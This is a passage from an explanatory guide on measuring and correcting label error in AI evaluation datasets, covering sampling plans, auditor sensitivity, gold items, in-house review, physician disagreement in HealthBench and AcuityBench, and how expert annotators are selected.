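This plan needs few checks but is unreliable. It rejects about one in eight batches with an error rate of 1% and accepts about one in five with an error rate of 5%. To design a better plan, the project team chooses an acceptable error rate, an unacceptable one, and how often it will tolerate wrongly rejecting or wrongly accepting a batch. It then finds the smallest n, with a matching c, that meets all four requirements. In a strict example from Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, the plan must reject at most 1% of batches with an error rate of 1% and accept at most 10% of those with an error rate of 3%. For a batch of 1,000, they give a plan with 428 checks and at most eight errors.

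Sequential sampling often reduces the number of labels an auditor has to check. The auditor checks one label at a time and stops as soon as the errors found so far are enough to accept or reject the batch. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues simulated this on CoNLL-2003, in which 6.42% of sentences contain an error. Under their strict settings, the auditor needed 92 checks on average to reach a decision, compared with 585 for a fixed sample and at least 803 to estimate the error rate with a narrow confidence interval. On IMDB, a dataset of film reviews with 2.01% wrong labels, the best sequential plan still took 462 checks, and the decisions were inconsistent because the true error rate lay between the acceptable and unacceptable rates. Sequential sampling therefore saves the most work on batches that are clearly good or clearly bad.

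### How dataset papers estimate their errors

Few projects do this arithmetic. Klie and colleagues reviewed 591 dataset papers and found that 52% of the papers with human annotation reported agreement, but only 18% reported an error rate. Of the 80 error rates in those papers, 64 came from a sample, and the median sample was 200 labels. No paper gave a statistical reason for its sample size. Many used a round number such as 100 or 200, or a percentage such as 5%.

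Auditing a fixed percentage of labels is a particularly poor rule, because precision depends mainly on the number of labels checked and very little on their share of the dataset. If the error rate is 5%, checking 5% of 1,000 labels gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, while checking 5% of 100,000 gives about 0.6. The review also criticises papers for reporting an error rate without a confidence interval, sometimes to several decimal places. It recommends checking at least 500 labels, or the whole dataset if that is smaller. Many expert benchmarks have fewer than 500 items, so by this advice their makers should check everything.

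TACRED's creators inspected 300 of the dataset's labels and estimated that 6.7% were wrong, but a later team rechecked the whole dataset and put the figure at 23.9%. Sampling luck can't explain the gap, although the review by Klie and colleagues presents it as a reason for larger samples. An error rate of 6.7% in 300 labels means about 20 errors, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 10%. At a true rate of 23.9%, the creators should have found about 72. They probably passed labels that the later team rejected, either because they overlooked errors or because they applied a looser standard. If the later team was right and the creators flagged no correct labels, they caught only about 28% of the errors in their sample.

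### When the auditor is wrong

An auditor can make two kinds of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of wrong labels that the auditor flags, and specificity is the share of right labels that the auditor passes. The auditor's observed error rate depends on both:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose 15% of 1,000 labels are wrong, and the auditor has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 98%. The auditor flags 60 of the 150 wrong labels and 17 of the 850 right ones, so the observed error rate is 7.7%, about half the true rate. If every label is yes or no and the project reverses all the flagged ones, it fixes 60 errors and creates 17, which leaves 107 wrong labels.

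A larger sample does not help, because it only makes the 7.7% estimate more precise. The auditor can also overstate the error rate. When fewer than about 3.2% of labels are wrong, this auditor's false alarms outnumber the missed errors, so a dataset with 1% wrong labels would appear to have 2.4%.

If the project knows the auditor's sensitivity and specificity, it can solve the equation for the true rate:

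true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example this gives (0.077 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.40 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.057 / 0.38, or 15%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and researchers now use it for AI models that grade other models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it because an imperfect judge generally gives a biased score, and an apparent improvement from one model to another may come from the judge's bias. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes how to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a separate group of items with trusted labels.

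The correction works well when the checker is accurate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI model to judge whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The model had a sensitivity of 87.1% and specificity of 96.8%. With those values, the formula leaves a raw rate of 20% at 20% but lowers a raw rate of 5% to 2.1%, because false alarms account for a large part of any low rate.

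With a weak checker, the answer depends heavily on the assumed values. The following table shows the true error rate for the same observed rate of 7.7%:

| Sensitivity | Specificity 95% | Specificity 98% | Specificity 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10.8% | 20.4% | 25.7% |
| 40% | 7.7% | 15.0% | 19.3% |
| 60% | 4.9% | 9.8% | 12.8% |
| 80% | 3.6% | 7.3% | 9.6% |

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to barely more than 1, because its denominator is then small. If they add up to exactly 1, the checker flags right and wrong labels equally often, so the observed rate carries no information about the true rate.

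The correction also fails if the checker finds nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge reviewed a batch of conversations with a transaction agent and reported no defects, while human reviewers confirmed 23. The judge recognised only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault. With an observed rate of zero, the formula gives a true rate of zero or less, whatever the sensitivity. The rule of three also needs adjusting for missed errors. If an auditor raises no false alarms but catches only 40% of errors, 100 clean checks give an upper bound on the error rate of 7.5% instead of 3%.

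### Why sensitivity is hard to measure

Measuring an auditor's sensitivity requires labels that are known to be wrong, and someone more reliable than the auditor has to identify them. But in expert work, the auditor is usually the most reliable person the project can afford.

Even with such a person, the measurement takes a lot of work. If 15% of labels are wrong, finding 20 wrong ones takes about 133 trusted decisions. If the auditor catches 8 of those 20, the estimated sensitivity is 40%, with a 95% interval from 19% to 64%. With an observed error rate of 7.7% and a specificity of 98%, the corrected error rate could then be anywhere from 9% to 33%.

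Sensitivity also varies with the kind of error. An auditor who has treated only adults may catch nearly every wrong adult dose but none of the dangers to infants. A project that measures sensitivity on known errors will probably overestimate it, since errors that somebody has already noticed tend to be easier to catch.

Laboratories that screen for cervical cancer have for decades had to estimate how many abnormal cell samples their trained readers miss under the microscope. Many have a second reader recheck slides that the first reader called negative. According to *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009), most laboratories that use this method report a sensitivity well above 95%, but large blinded studies put it at around 80%. The difference arises because the second reader catches only about 30% of the mildest abnormalities that the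 first reader missed and, in the study the paper cites, caught none of the more serious ones.

For example, suppose the first reader catches 80 of 100 abnormal slides and the second reader finds 6 of the 20 missed. The laboratory counts 86 abnormal slides and calculates a sensitivity of 80/86, or 93%, when the true figure is 80%. The fewer missed slides the second reader finds, the higher the calculated sensitivity, and it reaches 100% if the second reader finds none.

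Some laboratories avoid this by having a different reader take a quick look at every slide before the full reading. They can then measure the quick look's sensitivity on the abnormal slides that the full reading catches. If the quick look flagged 40 of those 80 slides, its sensitivity is 50%, so the 10 slides that it flagged but the full reading missed imply about 20 missed slides in total. Renshaw and colleagues used this method on 51,792 smears at a laboratory in Montreal and estimated its overall sensitivity at 85% in one period and 88% in the next, with individual readers between 64% and 100%. These figures may still be too high, because slides that are difficult in a full reading are probably even harder in a quick one.

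US laboratories recheck at least 10% of negative slides. If they picked these at random and the second reader caught 30% of the missed abnormalities in them, the recheck would find 3% of all missed abnormalities. Wales chose to recheck every negative slide for about 60 seconds. According to *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme, experts preferred this to a full recheck of 10% because it was as good at preventing missed cases. At least two Welsh laboratories also slipped known abnormal slides in among those being rechecked to test whether the second readers would catch them.

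### Gold items

Those planted slides are gold items, used here to test auditors. Klie and colleagues describe the usual procedure for ordinary annotators, in which experts label the items in advance and annotators who do badly on them get more training, redo their batches or leave the project. Only 9% of the papers with human annotation in the review reported using gold items.

Gold items are cheap on simple tasks, where they catch people who click at random, but expensive in expert work. Measuring an annotator's accuracy to within 5 percentage points takes about 138 gold items if the annotator is right 90% of the time. Having three experts work on each item at LexRubric's rates would cost $18,000 to $30,000 in total, before paying the annotators to label the items.

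With fewer items, the result depends too much on luck. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations (2012), smear readers who have failed earlier tests must score at least 90% on a set of 20 slides before they can read smears again. If every slide counts equally, a reader who is right 85% of the time passes such a test 40% of the time, and one who is right 95% of the time fails it about 8% of the time.

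Gold items also tend to be easy, because the experts who write them want answers that nobody will dispute and drop cases that colleagues argue about. In the earlier example, experts share a blind spot on one item in ten. If all the gold items are ordinary, these experts score 95%, although only 88.5% of their real labels are right. An expert who is equally good on ordinary items but gets every hard one right would receive the same score, so the test can't identify the person the project most needs.

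Annotators may also learn to recognise gold items. A physician may well remember an unusual case the second time it appears, or notice that some cases read more like exam questions than real conversations, whereas a crowdworker who has labelled thousands of photos won't remember any one of them. Replacing the items regularly solves this, but requires writing new ones.

Gold items also contain their writers' mistakes. Suppose the physician who writes them does not know the rule about infants and water, and marks the constipation answer safe. A paediatrician then fails the item, while annotators who don't know the rule pass. If the project retrains or removes low scorers, it may lose its best annotator and keep those who make the same mistakes as the physician. Some projects use the annotators' majority answer as the trusted label, which saves money but penalises lone experts in the same way.

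When an annotator's answer differs from the gold label, either could be wrong. If several good annotators fail the same item, or one gives a convincing reason for a different answer, someone should recheck the label before any annotator loses work over it.

### What labelling tools can enforce

Software can check every label at almost no cost. It can reject empty fields, forbidden values and contradictions, and record how long each answer took.

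Chun, Sussman and colleagues (2026), in *CEI*, describe a quality-control system that does all of this. CEI is a benchmark of 300 short scenes, each ending in an ambiguous remark such as "That's certainly one approach." Three students labelled each scene by choosing the speaker's main emotion from a list of eight. They also rated how pleasant the feeling was, how intense it was and how much in control the speaker felt. The system has four levels:

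| Level | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Format | Every required field is present and has an allowed value | The system rejects malformed records |
| 2. Suspicious patterns | One emotion on more than 80% of an annotator's scenes; answers in under 3 or over 600 seconds, or far from the usual time; a positive emotion with a strongly negative rating, or the reverse | 2.6% of 900 records flagged, no annotator excluded |
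| 3. Agreement | Three different emotions for one scene, or ratings that are far apart | Three different emotions on 94 of the 300 scenes |
| 4. Review | A trained reviewer looks at the flagged scenes and decides | 47 scenes reviewed |

The project's rules required all 94 three-way splits to go to the reviewer, so either the figure of 47 is wrong or the project did not follow its rules.

The automated checks at the first two levels flagged few problems, yet the annotators agreed poorly. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.21 overall, and all three chose the same emotion for only 14.3% of scenes. In one scene, a person whose sibling keeps skipping dinner duty says, "Oh, it's fine, go ahead and go." The annotators chose sadness, surprise and joy, all of which are on the list. Someone who misreads the scene as cheerful will choose both joy and a pleasant rating, so the check for contradictions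 won't catch the mistake. Chun and colleagues argue that most of the disagreement reflects real ambiguity, which is plausible, but the first two levels would have passed these records whether the labels were reasonable readings or mistakes.

Timing checks need particular care with experts. The CEI annotators typically took about a minute per scene, so an answer in under three seconds was almost certainly careless. But the system also flags anything over ten minutes as a sign of lost interest. A physician who spends fifteen minutes looking up a drug interaction would trigger the same warning, even though such checking is desirable.

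Required fields and fixed lists can make expert labels worse. A physician reading the constipation answer may think it is safe for a six-year-old but dangerous for a four-month-old. If the form requires a choice between "safe" and "unsafe", the physician has to pick one, and the record looks as certain as a label on an obvious case. The project team then cannot tell which labels were close to a guess.

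CEI's list of eight emotions has the same weakness. When Chun and colleagues gave the scenes to AI models, 46 of 2,100 responses were outside the list, including frustration, embarrassment, guilt and relief. These are natural answers, but the students' form did not allow them. The students also said how confident they were and explained their reasoning, which recovers some of the lost information. A simpler improvement is to add an option such as "cannot judge from this information", with a space for the reason.

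### Reviewers inside annotation companies

Many developers buy labels from companies that promise quality assurance, in which experienced staff review the annotators' work before delivery. In *Quality Assured*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2024) tested whether this review helps. Annotators at four companies outlined surgical instruments in images from keyhole operations. In-house reviewers then checked every image and changed whatever they thought was wrong. The researchers obtained the labels from before and after the review, and the companies did not know they were part of a study.

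The researchers also tested three versions of the written instructions: one of 168 words, one of 446 words, and one of 961 words with example pictures. The table shows the share of images with a severe error, meaning the annotator missed an instrument or outlined something that was not one. The figures are simple averages across the four companies.

| Instructions | Before review | After review |
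|---|---|---|
| Short text | 19.8% | 20.3% |
| Longer text | 19.0% | 15.5% |
| Longer text with pictures | 12.3% | 10.5% |

Review removed some severe errors when the instructions were detailed, but none on average when they were short. At one company with the short instructions, the rate of severe errors rose from 22% to 28% after review. Annotators with the illustrated instructions and no review did better than annotators with the short instructions and full review. Review hardly changed how accurately the outlines fit the instruments under any of the longer instructions.

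More corrections did not mean better labels either. Reviewers at one company changed about a third of the images and those at another changed about a tenth, yet the second company delivered better work with both of the longer sets of instructions. Rädsch and colleagues suggest that its annotators may have been more skilled, so there was less to correct.

Review probably had little effect because the reviewers had the same instructions as the annotators. Where the instructions did not say whether something counted as an instrument, the reviewers had no better basis for deciding. Outlining instruments also does not require a medical degree, and a reviewer who knows much more than the annotators could achieve more. Part of the improvement between rounds could have come from practice rather than from the instructions, because the companies always received the short instructions first and the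 illustrated ones last, although each annotator worked in only one round.

Reviewers were significantly more likely to improve an image's labelling if an instrument was too dark, overlapped with another or was partly hidden. Most images had few such problems, and reviewing them made little difference.

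## Why qualified experts disagree and how to record it

When a second expert rejects a label, the first may have made a mistake. But two good physicians can also label the constipation answer differently because the user never gave the child's age, or because the guidelines do not say how likely harm has to be before an answer counts as unsafe. A project will pay for rechecks that do not resolve the disagreement if it treats every disagreement as a mistake, and will keep plainly wrong labels if it treats them all as matters of opinion.

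### Sources of disagreement

| Source | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A physician who knows that infants must not drink water skims past the word "baby" | Looking again |
| Missing information | One physician pictures a six-year-old, another a four-month-old | Finding out the child's age |
| Vague standard | One physician counts a remote risk as unsafe, another only a likely one | Rewriting the criterion |
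| Strictness | One physician flags twice as many answers as another on every topic | Training, or adjusting for each physician's usual rate |
| One expert's reading of one kind of case | A generally lenient physician once treated an infant harmed by water and flags every mention of it | Discussion with other experts |
| Real dispute in the field | Psychiatrists with different clinical philosophies disagree about how a chatbot should answer a suicidal user | Recording both views |

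A remedy for labellers' uncertainty can increase disagreement between them. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) had people rate how similar two words were and how toxic online comments were, and measured each person's uncertainty separately from the disagreement between people. For the 10% of items where people were least sure, extra context reduced uncertainty by 21.4% for words and 25.7% for comments. For the 10% with the most disagreement, guidelines written after a discussion reduced disagreement by 22.2% for words and 11.2% for comments. But when every item got extra context, disagreement rose by 2.06% and 3.54% respectively. Neither task needs special training, so the effects may differ in size for experts.

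Disagreements also differ in how far apart the labels are. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), eight physicians marked whether a clinical choice promotes a given value, violates it or is neutral. Pairs of physicians agreed only 59% of the time, but 83% of their disagreements were between "neutral" and one of the other two labels, so they gave opposite labels in only about 7% of comparisons. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) makes a similar distinction for ordered scales. Adjacent errors are one step from the right category and usually reflect minor disputes about category boundaries. Distant errors are more than one step away, and a project with little time for rechecks should start with those.

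### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation in professional judgement. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) applies the book's categories to 14 medical studies. Level noise is variation in how strict people are on average. Pattern noise is variation in how particular people react to particular cases, after allowing for their usual strictness. Some pattern noise is stable. For example, a physician who once missed a diagnosis in a farmer may send every farmer with chest pain for a heart scan. The rest, called occasion noise, comes from passing causes such as fatigue, so the same physician might judge the same case differently tomorrow.

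Occasion noise can be large even among specialists. Dlugos and colleagues describe a survey in which surgeons judged the same written cases at different times. On 12 of the 19 test cases, at least 20% of the responses changed.

A variance decomposition estimates how much each kind of noise contributes. Suppose three physicians each score four chatbot answers for safety from 0 to 10:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Mean |
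|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Physician A** | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| **Physician B** | 8 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **Physician C** | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| **Mean** | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

The method treats each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + answer effect + physician effect + remainder

Physician A scores one point above average and answer 3 scores one point below average, so A's expected score for answer 3 is 6 + 1 − 1 = 6. A gave it 7, which leaves a remainder of 1. Across the table, the squared differences between the scores and the overall mean add up to 42. Differences between the answers account for 30 of this, which is not noise because the physicians largely agree that some answers are safer than others. Differences in the physicians' strictness account for 8, which is level noise, and the remainders account for 4, which is pattern noise. Real analyses also correct for chance variation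 in small samples.

Which noise matters depends on what the labels are for. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, gives a simulated example in which three people score 120 short texts. The variance is 0.871 between texts, 0.145 from strictness and 0.391 in the remainder. If the scores only have to rank the texts, strictness does no harm, because a strict scorer marks every text down equally. The reliability of an average over n scorers is then

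0.871 / (0.871 + 0.391/n)

or 0.69 for one scorer and 0.87 for three. If the level of the scores matters, strictness counts as error too, and the same calculation gives 0.62 and 0.83. Most safety labels are of the second kind, since a developer wants to know what share of answers is unsafe.

To separate occasion noise from stable pattern noise, the same people have to label some items again after they have forgotten their first answers. Half the average squared difference between a person's two scores then estimates the occasion noise.

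### The HealthBench analysis

The largest analysis of this kind for medical AI labels is *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, from February 2026. It covers 60,896 yes-or-no decisions by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case is one chatbot answer judged against one of 34 criteria. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

| Source of variation in the labels | Share |
|---|---|
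| Which physician judged | 2.4% |
| Which criterion they applied | 15.8% |
| Left over | 81.8% |

Unusually strict or lenient physicians accounted for very little of the disagreement. Removing the votes of the seven identified as outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

Still, 2.4% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points in how often physicians pass an answer, so a fairly strict physician would pass about 69% of answers and a fairly lenient one about 82%. If one physician graded all of one chatbot's answers and another graded all of its rival's, that gap could easily decide which chatbot looked better. Physicians may also differ more on other tasks. *The logic of medical reasoning* quotes an estimate that differences in skill explain 44% of the variation in decisions about pneumonia.

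The clearest cause of disagreement was missing information. For some of the conversations, other physicians had already recorded whether the user's question involved uncertainty and of what kind:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

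Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55. Real medical ambiguity had no measurable effect (odds ratio 1.01, 95% interval 0.82 to 1.25).

The 3.4% of variation in physician disagreement that these categories explain is a poor basis for calling the effect of missing information modest, as the analysis does. Most cases had only two graders, and whether two people split is largely luck, so even a perfect explanation would leave most of the variation unexplained. If supplying the missing information brought the 28.0% down to 13.2%, about 31% of all the disagreements in the table would disappear. Nobody has tested whether it would, since the analysis compared different conversations and did not add information to any of them.

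The result for medical ambiguity also does not mean that real disputes are rare in medicine. The physicians were judging whether an answer met a criterion. Two of them can agree that an answer includes a statement that the evidence is unsettled and still disagree about what the patient should do.

Disagreement was hard to predict. Given one disputed case and one undisputed case, a model using simple features such as text length picked the disputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models using numerical summaries of the text's meaning did no better than guessing. A project like HealthBench therefore has to collect at least two labels per item to learn which items are disputed.

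### What the leftover 81.8% contains

Some of the remaining 81.8% must come from real differences between answers, although the analysis interprets it all as pattern noise and occasion noise. Its statistical model includes the physician and the criterion but not the case, so when some answers clearly meet a criterion and others clearly fail it, that difference ends up in the remainder. Likewise, in the example with four answers, leaving out the answer effect puts 34 of the 42, or 81%, in the remainder, although the pattern noise is still only 4.

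Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) point out in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* that one standard measure of pattern noise can be above zero even when annotators agree perfectly. If every annotator judges the same 60 of 100 sentences plausible and the other 40 not, the measure gives 0.49. They propose a version that is zero when everyone agrees.

The published HealthBench figures allow a rough correction. Physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, and 77% of labels were passes, so:

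chance agreement ≈ 0.77² + 0.23² = 0.646

kappa ≈ (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) ≈ 0.36

This approximation treats every case as having two graders, which is true of 94.1% of them, and assumes that all physicians pass answers at the same rate.

For yes-or-no labels, kappa calculated this way is also roughly the share of variation that comes from differences between cases on which physicians agree. That share is about 36%, and the criterion accounts for 15.8 percentage points of it. The other 20 points or so must be part of the 81.8% left over, so about a quarter of that 81.8% is not disagreement.

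The analysis's main conclusion still holds after the correction. Disagreement between physicians accounts for about 64% of the variation, and differences in strictness explain only 2.4 percentage points of that. The rest of the disagreement depends on how particular physicians judged particular cases.

It is unclear how much of this disagreement is occasion noise, because no physician judged the same case twice. Occasion noise is the variation in one person's judgments of the same case at different times. The analysis cites a study in which pathologists re-examined the same breast biopsies. For biopsies with atypia, meaning abnormal cells that are not clearly cancer, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If HealthBench's physicians are similarly inconsistent on borderline answers, some of their disagreement is occasion noise.

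### Labels that leave room for doubt

The simplest way to keep disagreement is to store every label and publish them all beside the consensus. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018) do this in *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* by counting how many annotators chose each label. In their example, five of ten people describe a sound as "animal", three as "dog barking" and two as "walking". A majority vote keeps only "animal" and discards the more informative "dog barking".

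Individual labels still hide doubt if the form forces a choice. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians could mark an answer "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain", which meant that they lacked the expertise to judge. They abstained more often on questions they found hard. Nine AI models also graded the same answers, and seven of them abstained in at most 0.51% of their evaluations. The best model agreed with the physicians' consensus almost as well as individual physicians did, with a kappa of 0.694 compared with 0.709. A project that replaced its physicians with a model that rarely abstains would lose nearly all the warnings that an item is hard to judge.

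"Abstain" and "cannot be determined" should be separate options, because a single "not sure" button mixes two problems that need different fixes. When a physician abstains for lack of expertise, the project needs a different physician. When the text doesn't contain enough information for anyone to decide, another physician won't help, and the project needs a better item or has to set this one aside. HLE-Verified, a rechecked exam benchmark, sets aside its uncertain questions.

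Both options also let annotators avoid difficult work. Philipp and colleagues exclude abstentions from the majority vote, so only a few physicians may decide the consensus label for a hard question. Publishing the number of abstentions for each item shows where this happens.

### AcuityBench and its ambiguous cases

Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AcuityBench*, built disagreement into a benchmark from the start. It contains 914 descriptions of health problems, and the task is to decide how urgently the person needs care:

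- A: no appointment needed, just watch the symptoms at home
- B: a routine appointment in the next few weeks
- C: an urgent appointment in the next day or two
- D: the emergency department, straight away

The project converted labels from earlier datasets for 247 cases. Twenty emergency physicians judged the others, with five per case. They could choose one level, or a boundary label such as B|C if two neighbouring levels were both reasonable. They could also vote to remove a case that gave too little information. The project dropped the eight cases that at least three physicians voted to remove, which left 667.

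Suppose five physicians label a case B, B|C, C, C and D. The project takes every pair of labels and squares the number of levels between them, counting a boundary label as whichever of its two levels is closer to the other label. B and D are two levels apart, so that pair scores 4, while B and B|C score 0. The ten pairs add up to 9, an average of 0.9. Cases that average above 0.75, like this one, count as ambiguous. Of the 667 cases, 217 were ambiguous and the other 450 formed the consensus set. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.863 for the consensus cases and 0.041 for the ambiguous ones, mostly because the cases had been divided by how much the physicians disagreed. For all 667 cases, it was 0.545.

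A consensus case gets one label, based on the middle rating, while an ambiguous case keeps the whole distribution of ratings. Each physician has one vote, and a label on the boundary between two levels counts as half a vote for each. In the example, B gets 1.5 of the five votes (30%), C gets 2.5 (50%) and D gets 1 (20%).

To score a chatbot on an ambiguous case, the project asks it five times for a level and compares the distribution of its answers with the physicians'. One of the project's measures is the Wasserstein-1 distance, which adds up the gaps between the two distributions' running totals, so lower is better. The physicians' running totals are 0 for A, 0.3 for A and B together, and 0.8 for A to C. A chatbot that always answers C has totals of 0, 0 and 1, so its distance is 0 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

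| Model's five answers | Most common answer, scored against the single label C | Distance from the physicians |
|---|---|---|
| B, C, C, C, D | Right | 0.1 |
| C, C, C, C, C | Right | 0.5 |
| D, D, D, D, D | Wrong | 1.1 |
| A, A, A, A, A | Wrong | 1.9 |

Scoring against the single label gives the first two models the same mark, although only the first model's output shows any uncertainty. It also treats sending everyone to the emergency department as no better than telling everyone to stay at home, although no physician on the panel chose staying at home. The choice of measure also matters. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes competitions that use the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the shares for each label. That measure ignores the order of the labels, so it would not penalise a model more for being three levels off than for one.

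The 12 models tested had average distances between 0.816 and 0.957. It is hard to say how bad that is, because five physicians are a small sample. Two panels of five drawn from a large group of physicians whose views were divided as in the example would differ by about 0.4 on average. The project also selected these cases because their five physicians had split, so a second panel would probably split less.

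A firmer finding is that the models' answers seldom showed any sign that physicians were divided. When Linzmayer and colleagues pooled up to 15 answers from three leading models, more than half of the answers gave the same level in 91.2% of the ambiguous cases.

The project also asked an emergency physician from outside the panel to review 20 of the most disputed cases. For each case, GPT-5.4 had been given the panel's ratings, and had described the question that the right level depended on and chosen a level. The physician rated every description at least 4 out of 5 but agreed with the model's level in only 10 cases, and with the panel's middle rating in only 6. In one case, a person had pupils of different sizes after a head injury. The physician agreed with the model that the right level depended on whether the pupils had always been like that, but the physician chose the emergency department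 and the model chose monitoring at home.

One reviewer and 20 extreme cases are not much evidence. But someone could ask that patient about their pupils, so at least some of AcuityBench's ambiguous cases are disputed because a fact is missing. This fits the HealthBench result, and physicians who knew the missing fact might well agree.

### Mistake or opinion

The argument for keeping disagreement is that a single label can hide a real dispute, so that a model is marked wrong for an answer a respectable minority supports. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples, and pure error explained fewer than 25% of those disagreements. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) also examined three benchmarks and found that more than a third of the items fell short of high consensus on every criterion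 it studied. Reporting results separately for agreed and contested items takes little extra work and prevents one set of results from hiding the other.

The objection to recording a distribution is that it can preserve mistakes as if they were opinions. Suppose four of five physicians do not know that water is dangerous for infants, so the constipation answer gets 80% "safe" and 20% "unsafe". A model that always outputs "unsafe" is right, but its distance from the panel is 0.8, compared with only 0.2 for a model that always outputs "safe". Scoring against the distribution gives the dangerous model the better score, as a majority vote would, and makes the result look more careful than it is.

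This is a bigger problem for expert labels than for ratings of how offensive a joke is, where people can reasonably differ. The effect of water on an infant, for example, does not depend on who is judging.

Asking annotators to review their own labels later can help distinguish mistakes from opinions. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) analyses VariErr, a dataset in which four annotators judged how 500 pairs of sentences were related and explained each label. Two months later, the same annotators reviewed all the labels and explanations without knowing who had written them. If annotators rejected their own earlier label, it was probably a mistake, whereas a label they still accepted was more likely a considered view.

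Compared with other items, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an annotator departing from the consensus label, but only 0.68 times the odds of an annotator later rejecting their own label. This suggests that much of the disagreement on ambiguous items was sincere. The ninefold figure is probably inflated, because the researchers used the labels to decide which items were ambiguous.

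This test works well for slips but not for gaps in knowledge. A physician who has never heard of the danger to infants will accept "safe" again, so showing that the label is wrong requires outside evidence.

Such evidence sometimes reveals more mistakes than disputes. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, compared 985 clinical criteria in HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark, with medical guidelines. The guidelines contradicted 28 criteria and noted a lack of consensus or evidence for only 9. These numbers are rough because an AI model classified the criteria. The paper allows for an error rate of up to 3%, about the same as the share of criteria that the guidelines contradicted.

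A project should store every expert label and the reason for it. Before scoring models against these labels, it should correct slips, supply missing facts and check claims that a guideline or calculation can settle. If qualified experts still disagree, it should score models against the distribution of their labels rather than force a single answer.

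## Selecting, testing and paying expert annotators

Recording disagreement is worthwhile only if the annotators are qualified, have read the item and have formed their own opinions. That depends on how a project selects, tests and pays them.

### From application to real work

A careful project takes six steps:

1. Verify who the applicant is, and confirm the licence or degree with the institution that issued it.
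2. Record each annotator's speciality, tag each item with the field it needs, and match the two. "Physician" is too broad a field for the constipation answer, which needs someone who treats infants.
3. Have the applicant label sample cases under the project's own guidelines and write a reason for each label.
4. Admit the applicants who reach a threshold set in advance.
5. Repeat the test with new cases from time to time, because people's standards drift and they forget parts of the guidelines.
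6. Let annotators decline items outside their field, since some tags will be wrong.

### Credentials and work samples

A licence shows that someone passed certain exams, perhaps decades ago. Labelling also requires skills such as applying the project's definition of "unsafe" instead of one's own, and noticing what the user left out. People with the same job can differ widely in these skills, as the smear readers in Montreal did.

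Interviews about an applicant's résumé have a similar weakness. They can show that the résumé is plausible, but not that the applicant can write a good grading criterion. Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, has an AI system interview its applicants. Dzieza (2026), in a magazine article reposted as *你可能會是下個目標*, describes a former journalist whose AI interviewer asked specific questions about her résumé. A few weeks later, Mercor offered her work writing prompts, model answers and grading criteria, subject to a background check.

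A work-sample test measures the task itself. Suppose the test has 30 cases and the pass mark is 25. An annotator who is right 90% of the time passes 93% of the time, and one who is right 70% of the time passes 8% of the time. If all applicants are one or the other, the result depends heavily on who applies:

| Strong annotators among applicants | Strong annotators among those who pass |
|---|---|
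| 10% | 57% |
| 30% | 84% |
| 60% | 95% |

Credential checks are therefore still useful, because they raise the share of strong applicants before the test. A company that tests every applicant without checking credentials may admit nearly as many weak annotators as strong ones. Retakes also let in more weak annotators. A weak annotator who can try three times, with new cases each time, has a 21% chance of passing.

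The written reasons matter because a guess between "safe" and "unsafe" is often right. An applicant might correctly mark the constipation answer unsafe, but only because fruit juice contains sugar. This applicant would approve the next answer that suggests plain water for a baby. Reasons also help the project find mistakes in its answer key, although someone with the right training has to read them.

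The test should include a higher proportion of hard cases than the real work does, and the project should score them separately. If one item in ten is hard, a random set of 30 contains only about three hard items, which is too few to show which kinds a candidate tends to get wrong.

### Admission by agreement

Many projects set a minimum level of agreement that annotators must reach. For *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (Alim, Tamim and colleagues, 2026), undergraduates labelled about 200,000 Bangla social media comments on the 2024 uprising in Bangladesh as positive, neutral or negative. Their relevant expertise was that they spoke Bangla natively and had followed the events. Only those who reached a kappa of at least 0.65 in a qualifying round could start. All 14 annotators passed, with scores from 0.66 to 0.81.

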